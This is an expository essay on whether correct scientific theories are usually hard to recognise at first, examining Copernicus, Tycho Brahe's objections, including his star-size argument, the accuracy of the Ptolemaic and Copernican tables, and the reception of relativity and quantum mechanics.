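# Are correct scientific theories usually hard to recognise at first? The evidence from Tycho Brahe and the reception of relativity

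## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Several theories that scientists now regard as correct looked doubtful when they were new. Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves, although the accepted physics of his time offered good arguments that it stood still. Albert Einstein did without the ether, the medium that most physicists of his day thought filled space and carried light. People who defend a radical idea often conclude from such cases that correct theories usually look wrong at first, so early objections to a new theory should not count for much against it. Historians can check whether correct theories usually look wrong at first, but even if that is true, giving early objections little weight could be bad advice.

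Two philosophers of the 1970s put the historical claim most strongly. Paul Feyerabend wrote in *Against Method* (1975) that "no theory ever agrees with all the facts in its domain", and his examples include Copernicus, Newton and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Imre Lakatos held that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). Milder recent versions include Lagerros's essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* (2017) and the mathematician Terence Tao's remark to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao* (2026), that often "the ultimately correct theory initially is worse in many ways".

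Taken literally, the two philosophers' statements are too weak to help anyone defend a radical idea. One stray measurement is enough to put a theory at odds with some fact in its domain. Feyerabend gives the figures for Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 5600 seconds of arc per century. Classical physics accounted for all but 43 of those seconds, so the discrepancy was under one per cent, and astronomers kept Newton's theory for half a century in spite of it. Lakatos applied his phrase to Marxism and Freudian psychology as well as to Newton and Einstein. If every theory is refuted from the start, an early refutation doesn't distinguish good theories from bad ones. The version worth testing is the comparative one, that the correct theory looked worse than its rivals.

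Most of the argument draws on two episodes. The first began in 1543, when Copernicus (1473–1543) published the heliocentric theory, in which the Earth turns daily and circles the Sun yearly. It challenged the Earth-centred astronomy of Ptolemy, which was then about fourteen centuries old. The Danish observer Tycho Brahe (1546–1601) rejected the new theory, while Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) and Galileo Galilei (1564–1642) defended it. According to *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007), Isaac Newton's physics of 1687 settled the scientific case in its favour. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel made the first measurement of stellar parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position caused by the Earth's motion.

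Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the final form of general relativity in 1915. Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham had rival theories of the electron, and Max Planck was the first prominent physicist to take up the special theory. Walter Kaufmann (1906) and Alfred Bucherer (1908) reported measurements on fast electrons that bore on all three theories. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington led the expedition that tested the general theory, as Kennefick (2009) recounts in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*. The historian Richard Staley dates wide acceptance of the special theory to 1911. In *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, Brush (2010) dates most astronomers' acceptance of the general theory to 1930.

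### Four meanings of "hard to recognise"

The phrase covers at least four situations, and defenders of the claim tend to slide from one to another:

- Poor fit: the new theory matches the observations less well than the theory it would replace.
- Background conflict: the new theory contradicts other things that scientists of the time had good reason to believe.
- Expert rejection: leading specialists examine the theory and turn it down.
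- Slow acceptance: decades pass before most specialists believe it.

A new theory that fits the observations worse than its predecessor is easy to confuse with one that fits them about equally well. Singham claims only that a new theory rarely gives convincingly better results than its predecessor at the start, and he follows the historian Thomas Kuhn in rating Copernicus's system as only as accurate as Ptolemy's. An astronomer can reasonably choose between equally accurate theories on elegance or promise, but has a reason to keep the old theory if the new one gives worse results.

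A theory can also contradict accepted science while fitting every observation. Under Galileo's law of free fall, a falling body's acceleration is constant, whereas under Newton's theory it decreases slightly with distance from the centre of the Earth. Near the ground, the difference was far too small for anyone of the time to measure, so the same measurements supported both. Feyerabend concluded that rejecting a new theory for such a conflict merely favours the older one for coming first. That is fair where the evidence for both is equal, but less fair to Copernicus's critics. As Singham points out, accepting a moving Earth turned a whole class of solved problems in physics, such as why things fall down, back into unsolved ones. Background knowledge usually has evidence of its own, and a theory that discards that knowledge leaves the evidence to be explained again.

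A field may accept a theory quickly even when eminent scientists reject it. Albert Michelson, whose 1887 experiment with Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, believed in the ether until he died around 1930, as the physicist Michael Nielsen recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Most of his colleagues had given it up long before. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, complains that many histories infer a theory's reception from the published statements of a single scientist, or of none. Scientists may also pursue a theory, meaning that they think it worth working on, before they accept it as true. Planck pursued special relativity from the winter of 1905–06 while holding that experiment had not yet shown it to be true.

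Einstein's 1905 theory of light shows that a theory can be hard to recognise in some of the four senses and not in others. Einstein proposed that light sometimes behaves as a stream of particles, and derived an equation for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed the equation, but he still refused to believe in the particles. In his 1922 Nobel lecture, Niels Bohr granted that the predictions had been exactly confirmed, but called the hypothesis "quite irreconcilable" with interference, the standard evidence that light is a wave. Some physicists accepted the particles only after 1923, when Arthur Compton showed that X-rays collide with electrons as particles would. The theory's predictions therefore fit the photoelectric measurements very well from early on, but the theory conflicted with background knowledge, experts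 rejected it, and some physicists took nearly two decades to accept it.

Quantum mechanics broke at least as sharply with classical ideas, but physicists accepted it quickly, which is evidence against the claim that radical theories always have a hard time. Werner Heisenberg published the first version in July 1925 and Erwin Schrödinger published another in 1926. By Brush's account, the experts in atomic physics had accepted the theory by 1927. He cites a count of 203 papers on it, by 80 authors in 14 countries, submitted between July 1925 and February 1927. The older quantum theory had by then failed to explain helium and much else, and the new one quickly solved most of the problems. One prominent sceptic, Carl Wilhelm Oseen, helped to delay the Nobel Prizes for it until 1932, but his colleagues were already using the theory.

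### What "correct" can mean

If "correct" meant true in every part, hardly any past theory would qualify, and the claim would have almost no cases to cover. Copernicus was wrong to keep circular motions, which Kepler replaced with ellipses, and to put the Sun at the centre of the universe. Einstein's theory of gravity later replaced Newton's. Some philosophers go further and argue that because scientists have abandoned many successful theories, they will probably abandon the present ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses this argument as the pessimistic induction. Philosophers on the other side claim only that successful theories are approximately true.

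A more modest standard is enough for the historical question. A theory counts as correct if the central claim its critics disputed survives in present-day science, either unchanged or as a close approximation within known limits. The heliocentric theory meets this standard because Tycho disputed the Earth's motion, not the use of circles, which he also assumed. Newton's theory of gravitation meets it as an approximation that is accurate enough for nearly everything in the solar system. Lorentz's theory does not meet it. Physicists still use the equations that bear his name, but they no longer accept his view that the equations describe the effects of moving through an ether.

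Some theories are hard to judge by this standard. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits. Physicists gave up the orbits but kept the discrete energy levels, and Brush calls the model wrong "though very fruitful". The standard refers to what critics disputed at the time because otherwise an admirer could call any failed theory correct by counting only the part that lasted. The verdicts are also provisional, since present-day science may need revision.

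### Why a failed prediction does not settle the matter

Suppose you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but you walk down the street and see none. You might give up the belief, but you might also be on the wrong street, or the houses might be brick under a coat of plaster. You expected to see brick because you combined your belief with assumptions about where you were and what a brick house looks like. You would know that at least one of these is false, but not which one. The example comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses his views alongside those of the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had made the same point about physics early in the twentieth century.

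The extra premises are auxiliary assumptions. Write H for the theory under test, A for all the auxiliary assumptions together and O for the predicted observation. The reasoning then runs:

If H and A are both true, O will occur.
O does not occur.
Therefore H and A are not both true.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, illustrates this with Newton's theory. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity do not by themselves imply where any planet will be. An astronomer must also assume that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun far outweighs them, and that there is a particular number of them. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's motion in the same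 way, by postulating a planet, Vulcan, inside its orbit, but nobody could find it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory. General relativity gives Mercury an extra motion of 42.89 seconds of arc per century, and Simon Newcomb had derived a figure of 41.24, give or take 2.09, from observation in 1898. The two anomalies had looked alike, and astronomers in 1850 had no rule for treating them differently.

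Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Quine extended the point to all knowledge and held that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Duhem confined it to physics and thought that scientists can usually rely on "good sense" to decide which hypothesis to reject. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for instance, stopped defending the particle theory of light once Léon Foucault had shown that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although he could have modified the theory again to fit the result. Gillies adds that some hypotheses can be tested almost on their own. For example, enough observed positions that didn't fit an ellipse would refute Kepler's law that a planet moves in one. Good sense is not always reliable, though, and in 1915 Duhem himself dismissed relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

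Quine observed that when a prediction fails, people prefer to change as little as possible, and to change their least central beliefs first. Many of the auxiliary assumptions used to test a radical theory come from the science it would replace, and a cautious scientist gives those up last. A correct theory can therefore fail a test because an old assumption is false. So it is safer to speak of an apparent empirical difficulty, meaning an observation that seemed at the time to contradict a theory, whether or not it did.

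This is a good reason to expect that correct radical theories will sometimes look worse than they are, but defenders of any theory can use the same excuse. A believer in the planet Vulcan could blame the telescopes for not finding it, and Lakatos complained that Marxists explained each failed prediction after the event.

### Counting cases, including the failures

The claim that correct theories are "usually" hard to recognise at first is about a proportion, which a handful of famous stories cannot establish. People remember stories with a good plot. StarTalk's episode *Told You So! with Matt Kaplan* discusses a book subtitled *Scientists Who Were Ridiculed for Being Right*, and such a book includes only scientists who were right. The bias that comes from studying only the rejected ideas that later won is called hindsight selection.

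It affects scholars too. When Brush searched a large bibliography for studies of how scientists and others received new theories, he found that more than half dealt with just three: Darwinian evolution (about 20 per cent), relativity (18 per cent) and Freudian psychoanalysis (15 per cent). Quantum theory, which succeeded quickly, came fourth at 3 per cent.

Research on neglected discoveries has moved partly from collecting examples to counting citations. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), a study of research on "delayed recognition", the early work was largely qualitative. The sociologist Bernard Barber collected examples in 1961 of scientists resisting discoveries, and others added ignored papers from their own specialities. Eugene Garfield then searched citation records for papers that had gone almost uncited for years, and in 2004 Anthony van Raan named them "sleeping beauties".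 Unlike collected examples, citation counts don't favour dramatic cases. But they measure attention, and a paper can go unread without anyone having judged it wrong. The method also finds only papers that were eventually noticed, so it misses those that never were, whether or not they deserved to be.

A better test of the historical claim would choose theories without regard to how they were received, such as every major theory in a standard textbook. A historian would then use the evidence of the time to judge whether each theory fitted the data poorly, conflicted with background beliefs, was rejected by experts or was accepted slowly. The claim would gain support if most of the theories showed the same difficulty, and lose support if cases like quantum mechanics were common.

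Even a clear result would not support the advice, because such a list contains only correct theories. It would show how many correct theories looked wrong at first, but someone judging a new proposal needs to know how many of the proposals that look wrong at first are correct. Similarly, a symptom that nearly every patient with a rare disease has is still a poor sign of the disease if many healthy people have it too. Getting from the first figure to the second requires a base rate, the share of all proposals of a given kind that turn out to be correct, and an estimate of how often incorrect proposals also look wrong at first. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) use the neglect of base rates to explain why philosophers cannot settle whether a theory's success shows that it is true. Arguments from early failure also need a base rate, which is hard to estimate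 because most incorrect proposals disappear without a historian recording what their critics said.

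## Was Copernicus's theory better or worse than Ptolemy's when it appeared?

Astronomers in 1543 wanted a planetary theory mainly to predict where each planet would appear among the stars on a given night. This was hard because planets change direction against the stars. Mars usually drifts eastward, but about every two years and seven weeks it stops, moves westward for some weeks, and then turns east again. Ptolemy and Copernicus explained this westward movement, called retrograde motion, in different ways.

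### How each system makes Mars go backwards

In Ptolemy's system the Earth stands still. Mars moves round a circle called an epicycle, and the centre of the epicycle travels eastward round a larger circle, the deferent, which surrounds the Earth. When Mars is on the side of its epicycle nearest the Earth, its motion round the epicycle is westward and faster than the eastward motion of the epicycle's centre, so from the Earth Mars appears to go backwards.

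Copernicus did not need this large epicycle. The Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, and the Earth has the smaller and faster orbit. About every two years, the Earth catches up with Mars and passes between it and the Sun. Mars then seems to slip back against the stars, as a slower car does when you overtake it.

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's explanations of Mars's backward motion give the same result. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, notes that Mars's epicycle in Ptolemy's system is two-thirds the size of its deferent, and that the Earth's orbit in Copernicus's system is two-thirds the size of Mars's. Ignoring all refinements, we can give the larger circle in each system a radius of 3 and the smaller a radius of 2. In Copernicus's system, the Earth covers about 0.986 degrees of its orbit a day and Mars about 0.524. When the Earth overtakes Mars, the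 Earth is moving at 2 × 0.986 and Mars at 3 × 0.524, so the Earth gains 0.40 a day. Mars is 1 unit away, so it appears to slip back by about 0.4 degrees a day. In Ptolemy's system, the centre of the epicycle moves east at 3 × 0.524 while Mars moves west around it at 2 × 0.986. The difference is again 0.40, so Mars slips back by the same amount each day.

The two systems did differ on distance. In Copernicus's system, Mars sometimes comes closer to the Earth than half the distance to the Sun, whereas in Ptolemy's it is always farther away than the Sun. But the solar system is about 20 times larger than astronomers then believed, so nobody could have measured the difference with the naked eye.

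### The equant

Planets also speed up and slow down as they go round the zodiac, apart from their retrograde motion. Ptolemy accounted for this by placing the Earth on one side of the deferent's centre and a point called the equant on the other. The centre of the epicycle turns through equal angles in equal times as seen from the equant, so it moves faster along the deferent when it is near the Earth and slower when it is far away.

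Copernicus and Tycho both disliked the equant because they held that heavenly motions must be circular, with each circle turning uniformly about its own centre. *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (Blair, 1990) reports that Tycho thought the equant worse than a moving Earth, and that he praised Copernicus in a 1574 lecture for avoiding it. Copernicus had replaced the equant with combinations of off-centre circles and small epicycles, each turning uniformly. The combined motion was still uneven, and almost identical to Ptolemy's. Kepler and his teacher Michael Maestlin discussed this equivalence in their letters, but Tycho never mentioned it.

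Removing the equant gives little support to the heliocentric theory, because astronomers could do so while keeping the Earth at rest, and several did. The objection to the equant also rested on a false principle, since planets do change speed.

### Which tables were more accurate?

Astronomers usually took their predictions from tables, or from almanacs of planetary positions, called ephemerides, that were computed from tables. The Alfonsine Tables, compiled in thirteenth-century Castile, followed Ptolemy's theory. The Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold of Wittenberg published in 1551, followed Copernicus's. Any comparison of the theories' accuracy is therefore a comparison of such tables, whose errors include the mistakes of the people who calculated them.

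Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared the planetary positions predicted in sixteenth-century ephemerides with modern calculations of where the planets had been. Errors for Mars sometimes reached 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon, in the older, Ptolemaic ephemerides, and nearly 5 degrees in the Copernican ones. On one night in August 1593, Tycho found Mars about 4 degrees ahead of the Copernican prediction and 5 degrees behind the Ptolemaic one.

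Gingerich traces the Copernican failure to an assumption Copernicus took from Ptolemy, that planets move round their epicycles at a constant speed. When Copernicus turned the epicycle into the Earth's orbit, the Earth became the only planet to move at a constant speed on an off-centre circle, which put it in slightly the wrong place. Kepler later corrected the mistake.

Comparing the theories' typical errors gives a different result from comparing their worst ones. An essay in the journal Inference collects the comparisons Tycho made between his own observations and both sets of predictions from 1564 to 1601. Of these, 301 concern longitude, the position along the zodiac. The table shows how often each theory came closer. Its last two columns give the median of the individual errors listed in the essay, in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). The medians exclude one Venus comparison that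 concerned a date.

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Median error, Ptolemy | Median error, Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 9′ | 17′ |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 32′ | 31′ |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 61′ | 29′ |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 38′ | 39′ |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 180′ | 53′ |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 61′ | 18′ |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 76′ | 11′ |

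For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the Copernican tables were usually much more accurate. The Ptolemaic tables were closer for sixteen observations of Saturn, but fifteen of those fall between February and April 1600, and the difference in those fifteen was never more than 5 minutes of arc. For the Sun, the Ptolemaic tables were about twice as accurate. The observations are bunched in time, so the medians are only a rough guide, but they agree with Tycho's summary. Blair reports that Tycho wrote in 1590 that Copernicus came closer to the heavens than Ptolemy, although Copernicus was sometimes out by more than a degree for Jupiter and by three degrees or more for Mars.

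Ptolemaic predictions of latitude, a planet's distance north or south of the Sun's path, were more accurate than Copernican ones in 118 of 198 comparisons. In December 1591 the Copernican latitude for Saturn was wrong by almost a degree, and the Ptolemaic one by about 5 minutes of arc. The Copernican Prutenic Tables did better on the timing of lunar eclipses, though their accuracy depended heavily on who had done the arithmetic. For the eclipse of November 1584 they were out by 2 minutes of time, while predictions from Maestlin's edition of the same tables were out by more than an hour and a half.

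These figures refute the common claim that Copernicus was much less accurate than Ptolemy. The economist N. Gregory Mankiw made a version of it in 1990, when he wrote that the Ptolemaic system was superior for predicting planetary positions. Kuhn more cautiously judged the two systems equally accurate, which is true of their largest errors but understates Copernicus's accuracy for the outer planets.

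The essay in Inference goes further and concludes that astronomers had good reason, from observation alone, to adopt the Copernican theory. That doesn't follow, because better tables are not evidence that the Earth moves. Tredwell and Barker (2004), in *Copernicus' First Friends*, point out that an astronomer could adapt Copernicus's mathematical models to a stationary Earth and get the same improvement, as Reinhold and his successors at Wittenberg did. Tycho made all of these comparisons himself and kept the Earth stationary in his own system.

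### Counting circles

Copernicus's system was no simpler than Ptolemy's by number of circles, although it is also commonly said to have been much simpler. Gingerich counts only the circles that determine longitude, which makes the comparison fairer, and finds 15 in Ptolemy and 18 in Copernicus. Blair likewise notes that the finished Copernican model used no fewer circles than Ptolemy's. The best-known version of the claim is that Ptolemy's system had grown to 80 circles by the sixteenth century and Copernicus needed only 34. The 34 comes from an early sketch in which Copernicus counted his own circles, but the 80 has no such basis.

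Gingerich's calculations count against another part of the story, that astronomers kept adding epicycles over the centuries as errors came to light. When he recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, he found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's numbers. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries, and these agreed closely with the ephemerides of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early 1500s. Stoeffler would presumably have used a better, patched-up version if one had existed. Gingerich could find no sign of a crisis in Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus, though Kuhn had called its state a scandal.

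Copernicus's system was simpler in outline. A single yearly motion of the Earth replaced a large epicycle for each planet, and he added extra circles only when fitting the details. Blair thinks this simpler outline attracted Tycho and many of his contemporaries.

### What the heliocentric theory explained

In Ptolemy's theory, the planets' motions depend on the Sun's position in ways that the theory does not explain. When Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are opposite the Sun in the sky, they are always at the lowest point of their epicycles, and so in the middle of their retrograde motion. The centres of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles are always in line with the Sun's average position, which is why those two planets never stray far from the Sun. Ptolemy had to build these facts into each planet's model separately. Tycho complained in a letter of 1588 that he could find "no necessary cause" for them.

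If the Earth circles the Sun, all of them follow. An outer planet appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the planet and the Sun are on opposite sides of the Earth. Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun in the sky because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Tredwell and Barker find this argument repeatedly among Copernicus's first supporters. Gemma Frisius, a mathematician and physician at Louvain, wrote in 1555 that Copernicus had demonstrated the true causes of what Ptolemy could only assume. This was an unusually strong claim at the time, since most scholars thought astronomy could not provide such demonstrations.

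Gemma also argued that Copernicus's theory was more accurate, for example in predicting the time of the equinox. Tycho's later measurements count against that example, since the Ptolemaic tables were more accurate in every comparison he made of the Sun's position in March.

The theory also fixed the planets' relative distances from the Sun. Ptolemy gave each deferent a radius of 60 units and found that the epicycles needed radii of about 39½ for Mars, 11½ for Jupiter and 6½ for Saturn. Nothing in his theory explained why they shrank in that order, as Kepler pointed out in 1596. Nor did it relate one planet's units to another's, so an astronomer could enlarge or shrink a planet's deferent and epicycle together without changing any predicted position. In Copernicus's theory, each of these epicycles is the Earth's orbit as it would look from the planet. A more distant planet therefore needs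 a smaller epicycle, and dividing 60 by the epicycle's radius gives the planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. The results are 1.52 for Mars, 5.2 for Jupiter and 9.2 for Saturn, compared with present-day values of 1.52, 5.2 and about 9.5.

The planets' distances had been available in Ptolemy's numbers since the second century. When Copernicus put the planets in order of distance from the Sun, he also saw that the nearer ones move faster. He wrote that no other arrangement offered "a sure bond of harmony" between the motions and sizes of the orbits. Gingerich concludes that the theory came from insight, not new observations, and that someone could have defended it centuries earlier.

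### The missing physics

Despite these advantages, Copernicus's theory conflicted with Aristotle's physics, which worked reasonably well with the Earth at rest. Aristotle had taught that heavy matter moves towards the centre of the universe. As Singham explains, this accounted for falling stones, the Earth's round shape and its staying where it was. Aristotle's heavens consisted of an aethereal substance that naturally moves fast and in circles. As Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* (2014) describes, even a loaded wagon was hard to pull down the street, and nobody could say what would drive a ball of rock thousands of kilometres wide round the Sun. Copernicus speculated about alternatives to Aristotle's physics, but there was no successful one until Newton. Copernicus also had to put the stars immensely far away to explain why nobody could see any stellar parallax, which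 Tycho later made a major objection.

Copernicans had a physical argument of their own. If the Earth does not turn, the whole sphere of stars must go round it every day. Maestlin calculated that a star would have to cover 1,200 German miles, roughly 9,000 kilometres, every second, and thought this far more absurd than a turning Earth. An Aristotelian could reply that fast circular motion is natural to aethereal matter. Even if Maestlin was right, his argument supported only the Earth's daily rotation, and its yearly journey round the Sun needed a separate argument.

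### How many astronomers believed it

In *Copernicus' First Friends*, Tredwell and Barker looked for everyone who believed between 1543 and 1610 that the Earth really circles the Sun. They discuss eleven people and acknowledge that they may have missed a few. Their abstract puts the total at "probably no more than a dozen converts". Scientific American gives a similar upper limit for the number of serious astronomers who believed it by 1600.

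Even fewer firm believers were alive at any one time. Gemma died in 1555, and Georg Joachim Rheticus, who had published the first printed account of the theory in 1540, died in 1574. The English mathematician Thomas Digges died in 1595. The Spanish friar Diego de Zúñiga endorsed the theory in 1584 and argued against it in 1596. Christopher Rothmann, astronomer to the ruler of Hesse, defended it in letters to Tycho but seems to have moved to a geo-heliocentric position around 1590. Giordano Bruno, a philosopher who misunderstood some of the technical details, was burned for heresy in 1600. William Gilbert, the English authority on magnetism, endorsed only the Earth's daily rotation in print. Of the eleven, only Maestlin, Kepler, Galileo and the Dutch mathematician Simon Stevin were clear believers at the end of 1600.

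Many more astronomers used Copernicus's mathematics without believing that the Earth moved. Tredwell and Barker give no figure, but they say most early readers with enough mathematics to appreciate the book's technical innovations took this position. Reinhold built his tables on Copernicus's models and welcomed the removal of the equant, yet showed no interest in whether the Sun was at the centre. His successor at Wittenberg, Caspar Peucer, wrote a textbook that adopted Copernicus's distances for the Sun and Moon but argued that the Earth was central and motionless. An anonymous preface to Copernicus's book, which historians attribute to the theologian Andreas Osiander, encouraged this attitude by stating that an astronomer's hypotheses need only yield the right positions. Older accounts tend to exaggerate Copernicus's following because historians once mistook praise of his mathematics for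 belief in his theory.

### A fair verdict around 1570

Before Tycho built his observatory, there was little evidence about which theory was more accurate. In May 1564 Tycho, then seventeen, compared the positions of four planets with the predictions in two ephemerides. The Copernican one was closer for Mars and Jupiter, and the Ptolemaic one for Venus and Saturn. Five years later the astronomer Cyprian von Leowitz told him that Copernicus was better for the outer planets and solar eclipses, and Ptolemy for the inner planets and lunar eclipses. A fair judge would have considered the two theories about equally accurate, with Copernicus perhaps slightly ahead.

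The same judge should have been impressed that Copernicus explained with one assumption what had been a whole set of coincidences. That was a good reason to pursue the theory and to suspect that the planets' motions really do depend on the Sun, but not to accept the theory as true while Copernicus had no working physics for a moving Earth. The heliocentric theory clearly had one of the difficulties that a correct theory can face, conflict with background knowledge, but it fit the planets' positions no worse overall than Ptolemy's did.

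A cautious astronomer could therefore do as the Wittenberg astronomers did and use Copernicus's models without accepting that the Earth moves. Most of what Copernicus explained about the planets requires only that they circle the Sun. Few had considered that they could do so while the Sun itself moved, but in 1588 Tycho published a system in which the Sun carries the planets round a motionless Earth.

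## Why did Tycho Brahe reject a moving Earth?

Tycho, a Danish nobleman with royal funding, ran the best observatory in Europe on the island of Hven from 1576 to 1597. Moesgaard (1988), in *Refraction in Tycho Brahe's Small Universe*, estimates that he measured angles to about one minute of arc, roughly ten times more accurately than earlier astronomers. He kept a portrait of Copernicus on his wall, composed verses in his honour, and agreed with him that the planets' motions depend on the Sun, but would not accept that the Earth moves.

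### How the geo-heliocentric system works

In Tycho's system the Earth rests at the centre. The Moon and the Sun circle it, while Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun. The sphere of the stars turns round the Earth once a day and carries the Sun, Moon and planets with it.

An astronomer can turn Copernicus's system into Tycho's by holding the Earth still instead of the Sun. Suppose you draw the Sun, the Earth and Mars on a transparent sheet every night, placing them as Copernicus would. If you stack the sheets so that the Sun is always at the same spot, the Earth and Mars trace circles round the Sun. If you slide the sheets until the Earth is always at the same spot, the Sun circles the Earth and Mars still circles the Sun. The distances and directions between the three bodies on any night do not change. Mars therefore still appears to go backwards when it is opposite the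 Sun, and the planets keep the relative distances that Copernicus found. In *Tycho Brahe*, Dreyer (1890) writes that, mathematically, the two systems differ only in where they place the origin of the coordinates.

Observations of the planets' positions could not distinguish Tycho's system from Copernicus's, but observations of stellar parallax might. Nobody had detected any parallax, and there would be none if the Earth stood still. With the Earth at rest, Tycho could place the stars just beyond Saturn, about 14,000 Earth radii away, and did not need to explain what could drive a heavy Earth through space. His system seemed to combine the best of Copernicus, the explanation of the planets' dependence on the Sun, with the best of Ptolemy, an Earth at rest.

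Tycho's system had a problem of its own. In it, as in Copernicus's, Mars sometimes comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does, so its path must cross the Sun's. That would be impossible if solid spheres carried the planets, as many astronomers supposed. Tycho had found no parallax for the comet of 1577, which put it far beyond the Moon, among the planets. He came to think that the heavens were fluid and that orbits were only lines in a diagram. Goldstein and Barker (1995), in *The role of Rothmann in the dissolution of the celestial spheres*, argue that he took several key ideas for this view from his Copernican correspondent Christopher Rothmann.

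Tycho's system also fitted Aristotle's physics only in part. It kept the Earth at the centre of the universe, as that physics required. But Aristotle's heavenly matter circles that centre, whereas Tycho's planets circled a moving Sun, so their motions needed a new explanation.

Other astronomers thought of similar arrangements. Nicolaus Reymers, a self-taught mathematician who had visited Hven in 1584, published one in 1588 in which the Earth stays at the centre but turns daily. Tycho accused him of copying a discarded drawing, a charge that Dreyer considers unproven. As Reymers's version shows, the Earth's daily rotation and its yearly journey round the Sun are separate claims, and several of Tycho's arguments apply to only one of them.

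### The star-size argument

At the end of the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens called the sizes of the stars Tycho's "principal argument" against Copernicus. To the naked eye, stars look like small discs, and bright ones look wider than faint ones. Tycho put the width of a typical first-magnitude star, the brightest class, at two minutes of arc, about one-fifteenth of the Moon's. He put sixth-magnitude stars, the faintest visible, at a third of a minute. These figures were cautious for the time. Dreyer notes that Giovanni Magini of Bologna put first-magnitude stars at ten minutes, and that Kepler put Sirius at four.

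The argument needs one piece of geometry. Let *s* be a star's real diameter, *D* its distance from us and *α* the angle it fills in our sky, in radians. For small angles,

*s* = *α* × *D*.

Now imagine looking back from the star at the Earth's orbit, whose diameter is *B*. If the orbit fills an angle *θ*, then

*B* = *θ* × *D*.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

*s* / *B* = *α* / *θ*.

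The angle *θ* is also the amount by which the star should shift in our sky as the Earth crosses from one side of its orbit to the other. Because the distance cancels, an astronomer who knows how wide a star looks and how much it shifts can work out its size relative to the Earth's orbit without knowing how far away it is.

Tycho looked repeatedly for the shift in the pole star and other stars but found none. He could measure to about one minute of arc, so *θ* could hardly be more than that. A third-magnitude star looked about one minute wide, so the ratio *α* / *θ* was at least 1. If the Earth moved, the star would have to be at least as wide as the Earth's whole orbit.

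In a letter to Rothmann of 24 November 1589, Tycho calculated how large a star would have to be if the Earth orbited the Sun. He took the Sun to be 1,150 Earth radii away, which makes the orbit 2,300 across. For the orbit to span only one minute of arc as seen from a star, the star must be about 3,438 times as far away as the orbit is wide. Tycho put this distance at about 7,850,000 Earth radii, more than 700 times the distance of Saturn. A star that looks one minute wide at that distance must be about 2,283 Earth radii across (7,850,000 divided by 3,438). Tycho's figure was 2,284, nearly the width of the orbit. He then asked Rothmann to consider first-magnitude stars, some of which looked two or nearly three times as wide. If the yearly shift was smaller than one minute, every star would have to be farther away, and therefore larger still.

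In *Regarding How Tycho Brahe Noted the Absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, Graney (2011) calculates the sizes of all six classes of star from Tycho's measurements. The table shows three of these sizes, converted to multiples of the Sun's diameter.

| Class of star | Apparent width | Real width if the Earth is still | Real width if the Earth circles the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First magnitude | 120″ | 0.8 Suns | 440 Suns |
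| Third magnitude | 65″ | 0.4 Suns | 240 Suns |
| Sixth magnitude | 20″ | 0.13 Suns | 74 Suns |

By Tycho's estimates, the stars would be roughly comparable in size to the Sun and planets if the Earth stood still, but even the faintest visible star would be dozens of times wider than the Sun if it moved. His distance for the Sun was about twenty times too small, but correcting it would not have changed the comparison, because the Sun, the Earth's orbit and the stars would all have grown in the same proportion.

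Modern values for Sirius show where the mistake lay. Sirius is about 0.006 seconds of arc wide. Its parallax is about 0.38 seconds, but astronomers define parallax by the radius of the Earth's orbit, so the whole orbit as seen from Sirius fills twice that, or 0.76 seconds. The ratio is

0.006 / 0.76 ≈ 0.008.

The Earth's orbit is about 215 times as wide as the Sun, so 0.008 of the orbit's width is about 1.7 times the width of the Sun. Sirius is about that wide, so Tycho's geometry gives the right answer with the right numbers. His limit on the yearly shift was also correct, since the true shift of 0.76 seconds is far less than one minute. But his width of two minutes for Sirius was about 20,000 times too large. If Tycho had known the true shift but kept his own value for the width, his case would have seemed even stronger, because he would have calculated that Sirius was about 158 times as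 wide as the Earth's orbit.

Tycho's argument relied on a false auxiliary assumption, that the disc we see is the star's own. Scientific American explains that the width is really an effect of light waves passing through a small round opening such as the pupil, and nobody in Tycho's time knew that light behaves as a wave. Even the first telescopes showed stars as small false discs. According to an 1836 encyclopaedia article quoted by Graney, later astronomers could easily answer Tycho by denying that stars have visible discs, but they owed that answer to an instrument invented after his death.

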